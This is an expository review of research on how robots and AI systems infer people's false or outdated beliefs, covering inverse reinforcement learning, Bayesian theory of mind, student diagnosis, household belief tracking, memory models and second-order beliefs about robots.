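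Reddy and colleagues also tried estimating both unknowns at once. They adapted a method called simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD), which Michael Herman and colleagues had introduced in 2016. Herman and colleagues wanted to learn the real dynamics from less data by using the person's choices as further evidence of how the world works, and in their experiments they assumed that the person's beliefs were correct. Reddy and colleagues changed the method so that the beliefs could be wrong. The adapted version did better than acting at random but much worse than their own method.

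Joint estimation is hard because different pairs of goals and beliefs can produce the same actions, as with Alice's prescription. This is one case of a more general problem, since behaviour alone provably cannot separate a person's goals from their rationality. Reddy and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using tasks with known goals, so part of their method's advantage over standard IRL and SERD comes from having more information. Their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that the right dynamics were then usually too difficult to learn.

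*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of flawed behaviour to predict the reward behind it, without explicitly modelling the person's mistake. The examples have to come from people who make the same kinds of mistakes as the person the robot will later watch. Even when the prediction is right, the robot doesn't learn what the person has misunderstood, so it can't correct the misunderstanding.

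### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Researchers choose the false beliefs of simulated people, so Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 real people, who played Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. The landing site could be in any of nine places. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 in which the computer corrected their actions, and the researchers varied which came first.

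Seven parameters, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of these parameters and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Since forces are weaker in a slower game, this fits the researchers' impression that the players underestimated gravity.

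The researchers helped each participant using dynamics inferred from earlier participants' unaided rounds. When they later fitted the dynamics to each participant's own unaided rounds, they found the same result. So the players' errors had something in common, as one would expect if they shared a mistaken intuition about the physics.

With help, people landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18, which let them keep the craft steadier. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant. The method should produce this contrast, because the computer was replacing the actions people chose with ones that did what they meant.

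The sample was small, with twelve people playing a single game. The believed dynamics also had to be simple. In tasks with continuous states, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters, and they say that using more would require better remedies for the problem of multiple explanations. A household robot would have to deal with a person's beliefs about many more things than engine power and game speed.

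The algorithm also treats the person's beliefs as fixed. Reddy and colleagues think this is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it hard to control. But a driver who slides over one stop line will probably brake earlier at the next. Help might also change people's beliefs, because they see their actions produce different results. Players agreed much more strongly that they had improved over time when they had help, rating this 5.83 with help and 3.08 without. If they were learning how the corrected controls behaved, the dynamics inferred from the unaided rounds would gradually stop matching their beliefs.

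Finally, during training, the researchers have to know what the person is trying to do. In a game, they can tell the players where to land. A NIPS reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a specified reward in a real application.

### False beliefs or poor execution

The same reviewer raised a more basic objection, that people might know what the buttons do and still press the wrong ones because they can't choose the right action quickly enough. The reviewer was asking about the grid world, where the people were simulated and programmed to have false beliefs. The objection is stronger against the Lunar Lander study, where nobody knows what the players believed.

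Slow reactions could explain much of what Reddy and colleagues found. A player who understands gravity but fires the engine half a second late will look like someone who expects the craft to fall more slowly than it does. The researchers argue that the success of their help supports the dynamics they inferred. But the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have benefited a player with correct beliefs and slow reactions by giving them more time to react.

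Reddy and colleagues offer an explanation that partly meets the objection. People may know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them, so they plan with a simpler version. The inferred T describes that simpler version, whatever they would say if asked. This may be enough for a robot to predict a player's actions or correct their controls. But if the robot is meant to help by explaining, it matters whether the player has a false belief, because telling a player how strong gravity is won't help if they already know and can't keep up.

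An earlier experiment with two rhesus monkeys gives better evidence that faulty internal dynamics can cause errors. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained the monkeys to move a cursor to targets by brain activity alone, so muscles could not add errors. The researchers set the rule that turned this activity into movement, and they recorded all the activity that drove the cursor. They then estimated how each monkey expected its brain activity to move the cursor, and tested the estimate on attempts they had not used to make it.

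The monkeys reached almost every target, usually in less than a second, but they still made aiming errors on the way. The mismatch between the rule they expected and the real one explained about 65% of these errors. So even a skilled performer's errors can have a consistent cause, though an observer might mistake them for noise. Golub and colleagues had to assume that the monkeys aimed straight at the target from wherever they thought the cursor was. They also needed recordings from dozens of neurons, which a robot watching a person doesn't have.

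Without such recordings, researchers can give beliefs and execution separate parameters. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022) models a person following a target with a cursor. Its parameters cover blurred perception, unsteady movement, reluctance to make an effort, and any difference between the person's idea of the task and the real task. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates a user who has nearly correct beliefs about the mouse and cursor, but sees the cursor after a delay and has to predict where it is now. A model of Lunar Lander players with a similar delay could attribute some of their crashes to slow reactions.

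*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows that a bad action need not come from a false belief. It examines 3,194 moves in grid worlds by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers asked whether the model's bad moves came from wrong beliefs about the grid, unsuitable preferences, or a failure to act on what it had right. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, then moved into the wall anyway. An observer who saw only the moves might infer that the model didn't know about the wall.

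### The assumptions of a foraging animal

Neuroscientists often want to know what an animal believes but can't ask it. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that the animal acts rationally given its beliefs about the task, which may be wrong. They model the animal with a POMDP, so they have to infer both its fixed assumptions about how the world works and its changing estimate of the world's current state.

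In their example, an animal moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears. The colour of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. After the animal opens a box and eats, it knows the box is empty. It then grows more confident over time that the food has returned, and its confidence grows faster if it assumes that food appears more often. An animal that overestimates this rate will come back too soon.

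The animal might also come back soon because it doesn't mind the journey. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the animal's assumptions together with how much it minds each action. They start with a guess at all the parameters and work out what the animal would have believed at each moment if the guess were right. They then adjust the parameters to make its actions more probable, and repeat both steps until the fit stops improving.

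They tested this on a simulated animal with false assumptions. For example, food appeared in one box with a probability of 0.15 at each step, but the animal assumed 0.20. The method recovered the animal's assumptions and its costs. Unlike Reddy and colleagues, they didn't need to know the rewards in advance, but they did assume that the animal understood how the task was organised and could be wrong only about a few numbers. Because the simulated animal behaved exactly as their model describes, the test could show only that the method works if the model is right.

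*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied the method to real behaviour for the first time. Monkeys used a joystick to steer through a virtual space towards a briefly visible target, called a firefly. The fitted model captured their behaviour well. It suggested that when the controls behave unexpectedly, a monkey changes how much it relies on what it sees, and that it values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. A monkey that steers poorly towards targets to the side may therefore simply care less about reaching them.

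### Diagnosing students' misconceptions

Researchers in education used the same idea several years before Reddy and colleagues. A teacher who watches a student work can often tell what the student has misunderstood, and Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, wanted a computer to do this. They assume the student's goal is known, represent each possible misconception as a different transition function, and apply Bayes' rule. The prior can include what teachers already know about common misconceptions. The method can only identify misconceptions that somebody has thought to list, but it gives a probability for each one, so a tutor can see when several remain plausible.

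Students, unlike monkeys, can say what they believe, so a model's inferences can be checked against their statements. In one experiment, 25 people learned to steer a spaceship with unlabelled buttons. They entered flight plans to reach given places and stated what they thought each button did. For the buttons they had used, the model's best guess matched the stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans. This is a more direct test than the Lunar Lander study, where the researchers judged the inferred beliefs by how useful they were. Some of the remaining errors were probably unavoidable, since some plans would have left a human observer unsure too. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) later reported that the model was about as accurate as human observers.

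Rafferty and colleagues also analysed how 127 students played a biology game in which they equipped a microbe with mitochondria and chloroplasts. From each student's play, the researchers inferred how many of each the student thought was best, and this predicted the student's score on a later test. This is weaker evidence, because many things could make a student good at both the game and the test.

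In algebra, a wrong answer can come from a false belief about the rules or from a slip. *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) separates these causes by describing each student with six parameters. Four describe misunderstood rules. For example, a student may turn 2x + 3 = 6 into 2x = 6 + 3, moving the 3 across without changing its sign. The fifth is the rate of arithmetic mistakes, and the sixth, β, reflects how efficiently the student chooses steps. Someone who repeatedly fails to change the sign but adds correctly probably has a false belief about the rule. The model could interpret over 98% of the steps that participants in an online study took, and the arithmetic parameter correlated with their scores on a separate arithmetic test.

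A correct diagnosis should make teaching more effective, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2016) gave some learners practice in a skill that the model had picked for them and others practice in a random one. Overall, both groups improved by about the same amount. Among learners who had mastered some skills but not others, those with targeted practice improved more. A learner who is weak at everything probably benefits from practising a random skill too.

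A tutor can also choose tasks that make a student's beliefs easier to infer. In *Optimally designing games for behavioural research*, Rafferty, Zaharia and Griffiths (2014) calculate, before anyone has played a game, how much it is likely to reveal about its players. According to Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, the best designs for one game gave twice as much information as a design chosen without such a calculation.

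### Recovering a whole world model

Most of these methods estimate a few parameters or choose from a list of candidates, although Reddy and colleagues fit a complete transition function in their small grid. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices can reveal the whole transition function of its environment if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Their paper is about what an AI agent must have learned about the real world, but a variant of the result applies to false beliefs.

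Their algorithm offers the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and observes which way the agent chooses. The driver on the ice could face a similar choice. Suppose she will brake ten times at the same distance from a line, and must first bet on whether she will stop in time more than k times or at most k times. If she bets on more than k when k is 2, but on at most k when k is 3, she must think that braking works roughly 30% of the time.

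For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0, this is about 0.10. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices don't limit what the probabilities could be. They can reveal at most which action the agent thinks is more likely to work. The driver's late braking was more informative because the robot also knew how much she valued her time.

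The result resembles Reddy and colleagues' finding about training tasks, since in both cases an observer needs to see the agent pursue several goals. To recover beliefs that may be false, Richens and colleagues change one assumption and suppose that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, whatever really happens. The same algorithm then returns the agent's own model. It doesn't require the agent to be noisily rational, and it works even if the agent plans imperfectly. But a robot would have to see how a person acts under many specially constructed goals, which is far more than it could learn by watching them cook.

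Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The algorithm's average error in recovering the environment shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. These tests measured how well the algorithm recovered the real environment, so they don't show how well it would recover a person's false beliefs.

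People are also much better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines this unevenness in AI agents by studying which single transitions an agent can be shown to model accurately. For each transition, the researchers construct a set of goals that isolates it, and they look for guarantees of accuracy based on high performance on short goals. Under this approach, the driver's skill on dry roads would not be evidence of what she expects on ice.

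## Inferring false and outdated beliefs about the state of the world

The person who missed the swap of the tea and coffee was wrong about the present state of the world, unlike the driver on the ice. Such beliefs go out of date whenever something changes out of a person's sight.

A robot can infer such a belief in two ways. It can reason forwards from what the person could have seen. They were in the garden during the swap, so they probably think the tea is still in the cupboard. It can also reason backwards from what they did. They went to the cupboard, and people who want tea go where they think the tea is. The kitchen calculation used both methods. The initial probability that the person had missed the swap would have to come from forward reasoning, and backward reasoning from their walk to the cupboard then raised it.

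To reason forwards from what a person saw to what they believe, the robot needs to know where the person was, which way they were facing, what was visible, and what they believed beforehand. It doesn't need to know what the person wants, and it can detect a false belief before the person acts on it. But it goes wrong if the person looked without noticing, has since forgotten, or learned of a change from someone else.

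Backward reasoning can detect all of these cases, because people act on what they believe, however they came to believe it. But the robot needs a model of the person's goals and planning, and it has to wait for an action that depends on the belief. For example, if someone is wrong about the tea but only wants a glass of water, their actions won't reveal the mistake.

### The food trucks

The best-known model of inferring beliefs from actions is Bayesian theory of mind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested it with a story about a student who leaves his office to get lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From his starting point the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around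 the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck isn't in the scene. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had hoped for Lebanese, he would have stayed at the second.

The model treats the student as someone solving a POMDP. The state consists of his position on a grid, which he knows, and the arrangement of the trucks, which he may not. He can move in four directions, stay where he is, or eat. Each action costs 1, and eating brings a reward that depends on how much he likes the truck. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, with a small chance of missing something, and updates his belief by Bayes' rule:

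new belief in y ∝ P(o | x, y) × old belief in y

Here y is a possible arrangement of the trucks, x is his position and o is what he sees from there. When he rounds the building and sees the Lebanese truck, every arrangement with the Mexican truck in that spot loses nearly all its probability.

The observer works backwards from the student's path to his tastes and starting belief. It allows seven levels of reward for each truck, giving 343 possible sets of tastes, and a grid of possible starting beliefs. For each set of tastes, it approximately solves the student's planning problem, then uses noisy rationality to calculate the probability of his path given those tastes and each starting belief. Because it uses the whole path, his turning back at the end also changes the estimate of what he believed at the start.

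Beliefs and desires trade off in this calculation, so a confident student with a mild preference may take the same walk as a doubtful student with a strong one. Ignoring the Lebanese truck, suppose that looking behind the building takes ten extra steps. The detour is worthwhile if the probability the student gives to the Mexican truck being there, multiplied by how many extra steps he would walk to eat there instead of at the Korean truck, is more than 10. If he would walk 20 extra steps, he must think the truck is more than 50% likely to be there. If he would walk 80, anything above 12.5% is enough.

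Sixteen participants watched animations of such walks, then rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues correlated the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and two reduced versions. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with people's ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

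| What the model assumes about the student | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| He has his own belief and updates it as he looks | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| He knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| He has his own belief but never updates it | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The middle row shows the results under the shared-belief assumption. This assumption could hardly have done well at inferring beliefs, but it also did worse at inferring desires, because a student who knew where the trucks were would have no reason to walk around the building and back.

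Baker and colleagues (2017) reported correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs over 73 scenarios. Averaging over scenarios of the same type raised these to 0.97 and 0.91. For the shared-belief version, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. These figures appear to come from a new analysis of the 2011 data rather than a replication, because the number of scenarios, the makeup of the participant group and the number of excluded participants (one) are the same.

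The 2017 paper also tested a simple rule that related the student's movements directly to people's ratings, with no model of his mind. The rule matched their judgements of belief about as well as the full model did, at 0.77, which complicates the case for the model. But the rule had ten weights fitted to the ratings, its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, and it did worst of all on desires, at 0.62.

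A further experiment gives stronger evidence for the full model. In it, 176 participants saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts stood. They knew which carts he preferred and that either of his two favourites might be closed. If he looked north, then west, and went back north, participants concluded that his second choice was in the north and his favourite was in the west but closed. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even after the researchers refitted the rule with 48 weights.

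All these comparisons test the model against the judgments of human onlookers. The student was a shape on a screen and had no real beliefs, so a high correlation shows that the model infers mental states as people do, but not that its inferences are accurate. The correlation also depends on the student's route making sense. In five of the original 78 scenarios, no combination of tastes and beliefs could justify the route, and these scenarios produced most of the model's largest departures from people's judgments in 2011. The 2017 analysis leaves them out.

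In both analyses, the model matched people's judgments about beliefs less closely than their judgments about desires. Baker and colleagues suggest in the 2011 paper that this is because a hand moving towards a glass shows that the person wants to drink, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it.

### Keeping a record of what a person has seen

Roboticists have mostly worked forward from what a person has seen to what that person believes. In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (2009), Breazeal, Gray and Berlin built a system that let a humanoid robot infer a partner's beliefs, intentions and desires from visible behaviour. The robot kept a record of what the partner had seen, separate from its own knowledge. In 2016 Devin and Alami applied the idea to joint tasks, such as a person and a robot moving objects together. *Robust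 Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes how that robot compared its own knowledge with its estimate of the person's, and spoke up when a difference could endanger the shared plan.

A record of this kind has to distinguish facts a person can observe afterward from facts they can't. Favier and colleagues give the example of a robot that adds sugar to someone's coffee and pushes the cup closer while the person isn't paying attention. When the person looks back, they can see that the cup has moved, but they can't see the sugar. In their system, a person learns facts like the cup's position by being in the right place at any later time, but learns facts like the presence of sugar only by performing the action, watching it, or hearing about it.

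These systems work with facts that a designer has listed in advance. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, wanted a robot to manage with a colour and depth camera, knowledge of its own position, and an initial map of the house. The robot keeps two copies of the map, one for itself and one for the person. Each is a list of objects with their kinds and positions. The robot updates its own copy with whatever its camera detects. Whenever it sees the person, it does the following:

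1. It estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to read from across a room.
2. It selects the objects on its own map that lie in their field of view with no wall in the way.
3. It uses those objects to update the person's copy.
4. If the person has been out of sight, it guesses the route they took since it last saw them, and repeats the update along that route.

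The robot then decides which remembered object each sighting belongs to. It matches objects of the same kind to minimize the total distance between their old and new positions. If the person remembers mugs at 0 and 4 metres along a counter and now sees one at 3 metres, the robot moves the second mug to 3 metres in its model of the person's beliefs and leaves the first where it was. To keep the matching one-to-one, someone has to tell the robot when an object enters or leaves the house.

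Kolb and colleagues use the same kind of matching to measure how far apart two sets of beliefs are. They call the measure SMCC, for "summed minimum cost by class":

SMCC(A, B) = Σ minCost(A_c, B_c)

The sum runs over the object classes c, and minCost is the smallest total distance the objects would have to move to turn one set of positions into the other. If the person thinks the mugs are at 0 and 4 metres and the robot's estimate is 1 and 5, the best pairing gives 1 + 1 = 2 metres, or 1 metre per object. The measure treats the mugs as interchangeable, so an object whose identity matters, such as one person's own mug, needs its own class.

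### A house after a party

The system was tested in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with a scenario called "Parents are Out!" A person leaves a tidy house, and the children throw a party that leaves most objects in the wrong place. The person then returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows. The person's beliefs about where things are start out badly out of date and improve as the person looks around, though some are still wrong at the end.

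The robot's estimate of these beliefs was off by an average of 0.36 metres per object, much less than the error in the beliefs themselves. Faults in the simulator accounted for more than a third of the 0.36 metres. The error stayed the same when the simulator supplied perfect information about the objects and the person's pose and path, so the robot's perception wasn't the cause. Removing the guesses about the person's route also made no real difference, probably because the robot was following the person closely. This scenario therefore gives little evidence of how well the robot would do with someone it sees only now and then.

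The simulated person also noticed everything in view and matched objects by the same rule as the robot. The test therefore shows that the robot can reconstruct the beliefs of a perfectly attentive person, but real people overlook things in plain view. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" and "not seen" with a probability that depends on how long an object was in view and at what angle, but they know of no data on what people in a realistic home or workplace actually notice.

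They also demonstrated the system on a physical robot, a Stretch RE2, but give no accuracy figures for the demonstration. The robot kept a map, found a person and inferred their beliefs, although the hardware substantially limited the map.

A more basic weakness of the design is that the robot fills in the person's map from its own. Suppose the robot's map shows the keys in the hall, but somebody has moved them to the kitchen. When the person walks through the hall, the robot records that the person has seen the keys there. Both maps now contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. The robot still partly assumes that the person shares its beliefs, because it can represent them as knowing less than it does but not as knowing something it doesn't.

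### Knowing that someone knows

People often know things that a robot doesn't. *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot and a person assembling a table. The tabletop the robot is holding blocks its view of the peg and the hole, but the person can see both. If the robot can work out that the person knows how far apart the peg and hole are, it can ask.

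LEAPT samples complete states of the world that fit what the robot has seen, generates what the person would see in each one, and infers what they would then believe. If the hole's location varies across the samples, but the person sees it clearly in all of them, the robot can conclude that the person knows where the hole is, even though the robot doesn't.

The samples have to be varied for this to work. When Chen and colleagues used a standard neural network model, it tended to produce a single blurry average of the possibilities. So they split the model's internal state into a part the robot can observe and a part it can't, and trained the model to generate the hidden part from the visible part. The model received complete views of the scene only during training.

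In one test of LEAPT, a person sees which of two boxes contains a drill and then walks away. The robot can't see into the boxes, but it may then switch them. If it does, the drill has moved from left to right in half of the sampled worlds, and the person still thinks it is on the left. In the other half, the directions are reversed. The robot can therefore be sure that the person is wrong without knowing where the drill is or where the person thinks it is, which a single map can't represent. In simulation, LEAPT captured this false belief and the standard models didn't.

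Chen and colleagues also tested LEAPT with 12 people in virtual reality, where it predicted their beliefs significantly better than the standard models in both tasks. The tasks were the table assembly and one in which the robot had to work out what a person saw on a screen, so the study didn't include false beliefs. The researchers also determined what participants actually believed from what they told the robot, so the robot had heard the relevant information before it made its prediction. LEAPT requires the person's pose, and its model of the person is a copy of the robot's model of itself. Like Kolb's system, it can't represent someone who sees something and then forgets it.

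### Forgetting

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) address forgetting in *More Than Irrational*. Someone looking for their phone may search several unlikely places because they no longer remember where they last used it. An observer who assumes they have a good memory will find this irrational. Zhu and colleagues instead model the person as drawing sensible conclusions from a faulty memory and then acting well on them.

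A person starts in a corridor of a T-shaped maze and can look into a room at the bottom, where an object shows which arm of the T is the right one. The sooner they reach that arm, the larger their reward. At every step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, the chance of still remembering a single sighting after three steps is 0.6³, or about 22%.

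The simulated people learned to act in ways that suited their own memories:

| Chance of losing a memory at each step (θ) | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the right arm |
| 0.4 | Looks for longer, to store several sightings |
| 0.7 | Sets off, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Doesn't look at all, and guesses |

The last person might seem careless or indifferent to the reward, but looking would only cost them time.

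An observer has to infer both θ and what the person remembers at each moment. With m for the present contents of memory and m′ for the contents one step earlier, Bayes' rule gives

P(m, θ | history) ∝ P(action | m, θ) × Σ P(m | m′, θ, new observation) × P(m′, θ | earlier history)

The sum runs over everything the person might have remembered a step earlier. The number of possible memories grows so fast that the exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a nested particle filter, in which each particle is a weighted guess. The outer particles are guesses at θ, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at what someone with that θ now remembers.

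At each step, the filter updates every inner particle with the new observation and randomly deletes memories from it at the rate set by its θ. It then computes the belief each particle would give the person and how probable that belief makes the person's action. Guesses that made the action probable gain weight. When someone turns back to look at the object again, a θ of zero loses most of its weight, because a person who still remembered the object would have kept going.

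This combines the two routes, because what the person saw limits what they could remember, and their actions show how much they still remember. The error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Some values were hard to tell apart early on. In one run where θ was 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

This evidence all comes from simulated people who forgot exactly as the observer's model assumed. The observer also knew the rules of the maze, the person's goal and everything the person had seen. Real memory doesn't lose each sighting with a fixed probability, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their model of forgetting is probably too simple to describe realistic people. They also trained a simulated assistant on these estimates. It mostly didn't intervene when people had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what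 they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to go.

### Current models in a simulated home

Large AI models that take in images and text might track a person's beliefs without any of these methods. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two household simulators, where the model controls a robot that watches people. In some episodes a person has a false belief, usually about where something is. In others the person has an unstated goal, such as finding an object. The robot has to help when the person gets stuck and do nothing otherwise. In one episode, David wrongly believes he knows where an apple is. The robot should wait until this stops him from finding it, then fetch the apple from the refrigerator.

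The researchers tested nine existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded. They compared them with a system of their own called MindClaw, which keeps a table of where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. These were the main results:

| System | Tasks completed | Intervened in time when the person needed help | Stayed silent when they didn't |
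|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 35.71% | 99.90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 10.59% | 99.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0.00% | 86.61% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.00% | 12.05% | 94.27% |

The other six models completed no tasks. The high scores for silence mean little, because several models rarely did anything. One of them, OneThinker, stayed silent through every episode and so scored 100%.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate score for correcting false beliefs, so these figures can't separate misread beliefs from other causes of failure, such as misreading a goal, choosing the wrong moment or producing the wrong sequence of actions. The best evidence that beliefs matter comes from tests that removed parts of MindClaw. The full system completed about one task in seven. Without its table of beliefs, it completed none, and it generated no action in 76% of the cases that called for one.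 Without a set of rules learned from earlier attempts, it completed 3.06%, partly because it often failed to record what a person believed.

### Beliefs that change during a task

Even when a robot has correctly inferred what someone believes, it soon has to update that inference because people's beliefs change. In the food-truck experiment, the model that gave the student a belief but never updated it was even worse at inferring his desires than the model that assumed he knew everything, because it couldn't explain why he turned round.

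Favier and colleagues show how this affects planning with an example in which a person and a robot cook pasta. While the person is out of the kitchen fetching the pasta, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. The person can see that the stove is on when they return, so the robot doesn't need to mention it. But they can't see the salt, and they won't add the pasta until they know the water is salted, so they could wait forever unless the robot tells them.

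Favier and colleagues compared their planner with an older one that treated the person and the robot as immediately aware of every action the other took. They tested both planners on simulated cooking and packing tasks, and in most cases the person and the robot started with different beliefs. The older planner found a workable plan 21.8% of the time, and the new one always did. In about 38% of the new planner's plans, the robot didn't have to say anything because the person would find out what they needed by looking. These results depend on the assumptions that the robot is always right about the world and that people notice everything they could.

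People also revise their beliefs when something isn't where they expected it. The food-truck model handles this easily, since a person who sees an empty parking spot knows that neither truck is there. It is harder for systems that record only the objects a person sees. Favier's planner can't represent someone noticing that the pasta isn't in the kitchen, so the robot has to tell them. The matching rule that Kolb and colleagues describe updates the locations of objects the person sees, but has no step for an object they look for and don't find.

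Newer methods that learn from data don't yet solve the problem. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer simulated pedestrians' preferences, and which of 24 places they think are closed, from their routes. Unlike Bayesian theory of mind, this doesn't require a planning model specified by hand, but the network needs training examples labelled with the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which only a simulator can supply. The network relies on changes of habit. If someone who often went to a café has recently stopped going, they may think it has closed. But beliefs stay fixed within a single walk, so a simulated pedestrian who thinks the café is closed can walk past its open door and still think it's closed.

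## Inferring what a person believes about the robot

A person can know where everything is and what every action does, and still be wrong about the robot. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) describes people who have to walk past a robot arm that is putting objects into a box. Someone who is confident that the arm will stay close to the box takes the short way and narrowly misses it. Someone who thinks it might suddenly swing elsewhere takes a longer way around. Both just want to get past, but a robot that ignores what people expect of it might conclude that the second person isn't in a hurry.

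First-order inference is about what a person believes about the world, such as where the tea is, while second-order inference is about what they believe about the robot, including its goals, its plans and how it will move. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, express second-order inference as a nested thought, in which the robot thinks that the person thinks that the robot's goal is G. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, argue that an AI system needs both kinds. A model of the person's task and goals lets it anticipate what they will need, and a model of how they see the system lets it act in ways they can understand.

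### Inferring the belief from a person's path

A robot could ask a person what they expect of it, but this would interrupt them. It could also reason forwards from what the person has seen it do, but it would have to know what they noticed and what they believed at the start. Brooks and Szafir wanted to find out whether a robot could instead reason backwards from the person's movements to what they expect.

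Their method uses an interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi developed in 2005. It adds a model of each other agent to the state of an ordinary POMDP, so the person may also be uncertain about what those agents are like. These models can contain further models, as when the robot thinks about what the person thinks the robot thinks. Brooks and Szafir avoid this regress. In their simplified version, the person sees the whole environment, and their model of the robot is just a rule, m, that gives the probability of each robot action in each state. The value of an action to the person is then:

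Q(s, m, a) = Σ P(r | s, m) × [R(s, a, r) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a, r) × V(s′, m)]

Here a is the person's action and r is the robot's. The outer sum runs over everything the robot might do, weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. The observer assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule to the whole path:

P(m | path) ∝ P(m) × Π P(a | s, m)

The sign Π means that the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the person's actions together.

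To apply this to the arm with invented numbers, suppose that the short way past is worth 3, the long way is worth 2, a collision subtracts 10, and β is 1. Someone who is sure the arm will stay near the box takes the short way 73% of the time. For someone who sees a 20% chance of a collision, the short way is worth only 1 on average, so they take it 27% of the time. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person take the long way once raises the probability that they distrust the arm to 73%, and seeing it a second time raises it to 88%. The robot also needs information about how much the person values their time, because someone out for a stroll might take the long way whatever they thought of the arm.

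Brooks and Szafir tested the method online with 102 people. Each participant moved a character across a grid to one of three squares in the top row, taking turns with a virtual robot that started near the middle. One kind of robot stood still, one moved at random, one headed for the participant's starting square, and one chased the participant. Before facing each kind, participants read how it would behave, practised getting past it, and had to predict its next move correctly, so the researchers could be fairly sure what each participant believed about it. They used the data from 10 people to set the rewards in the model and tested the model on the other 92.

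The method identified the kind of robot the participant had in mind in 45.2% of trials (25% by chance) and ranked it in the top two in 78.5% (50% by chance). Most errors confused the robot that stood still with the one that had a fixed destination, both of which are safe to pass closely, or the random robot with the chasing one, both of which are unsafe. An observer who could always tell a safe robot from an unsafe one, but had to guess within each pair, would have been right 50% of the time. So the paths mainly revealed whether people thought they could safely pass close to the robot. This may be all a robot needs to know to decide whether to slow down or tell someone what it is about to do.

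However, the study wasn't designed for participants to hold false beliefs about the robot, which are the most important ones to detect. The method doesn't require a belief to be true, but it assumes that the belief stays the same. Someone who wrongly expected the robot to stand still would probably change their mind as soon as it moved. Brooks and Szafir suggest combining their method with forward reasoning, so that the robot can allow for what the person has just seen it do.

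They had also expected second-order inference to help the robot work out where people were going. They compared a method that averaged over all four possible beliefs about the robot with one that assumed everyone saw it as a fixed obstacle. The fixed-obstacle method did slightly better early in a trial and the averaging method slightly better later, but overall they performed about equally well.

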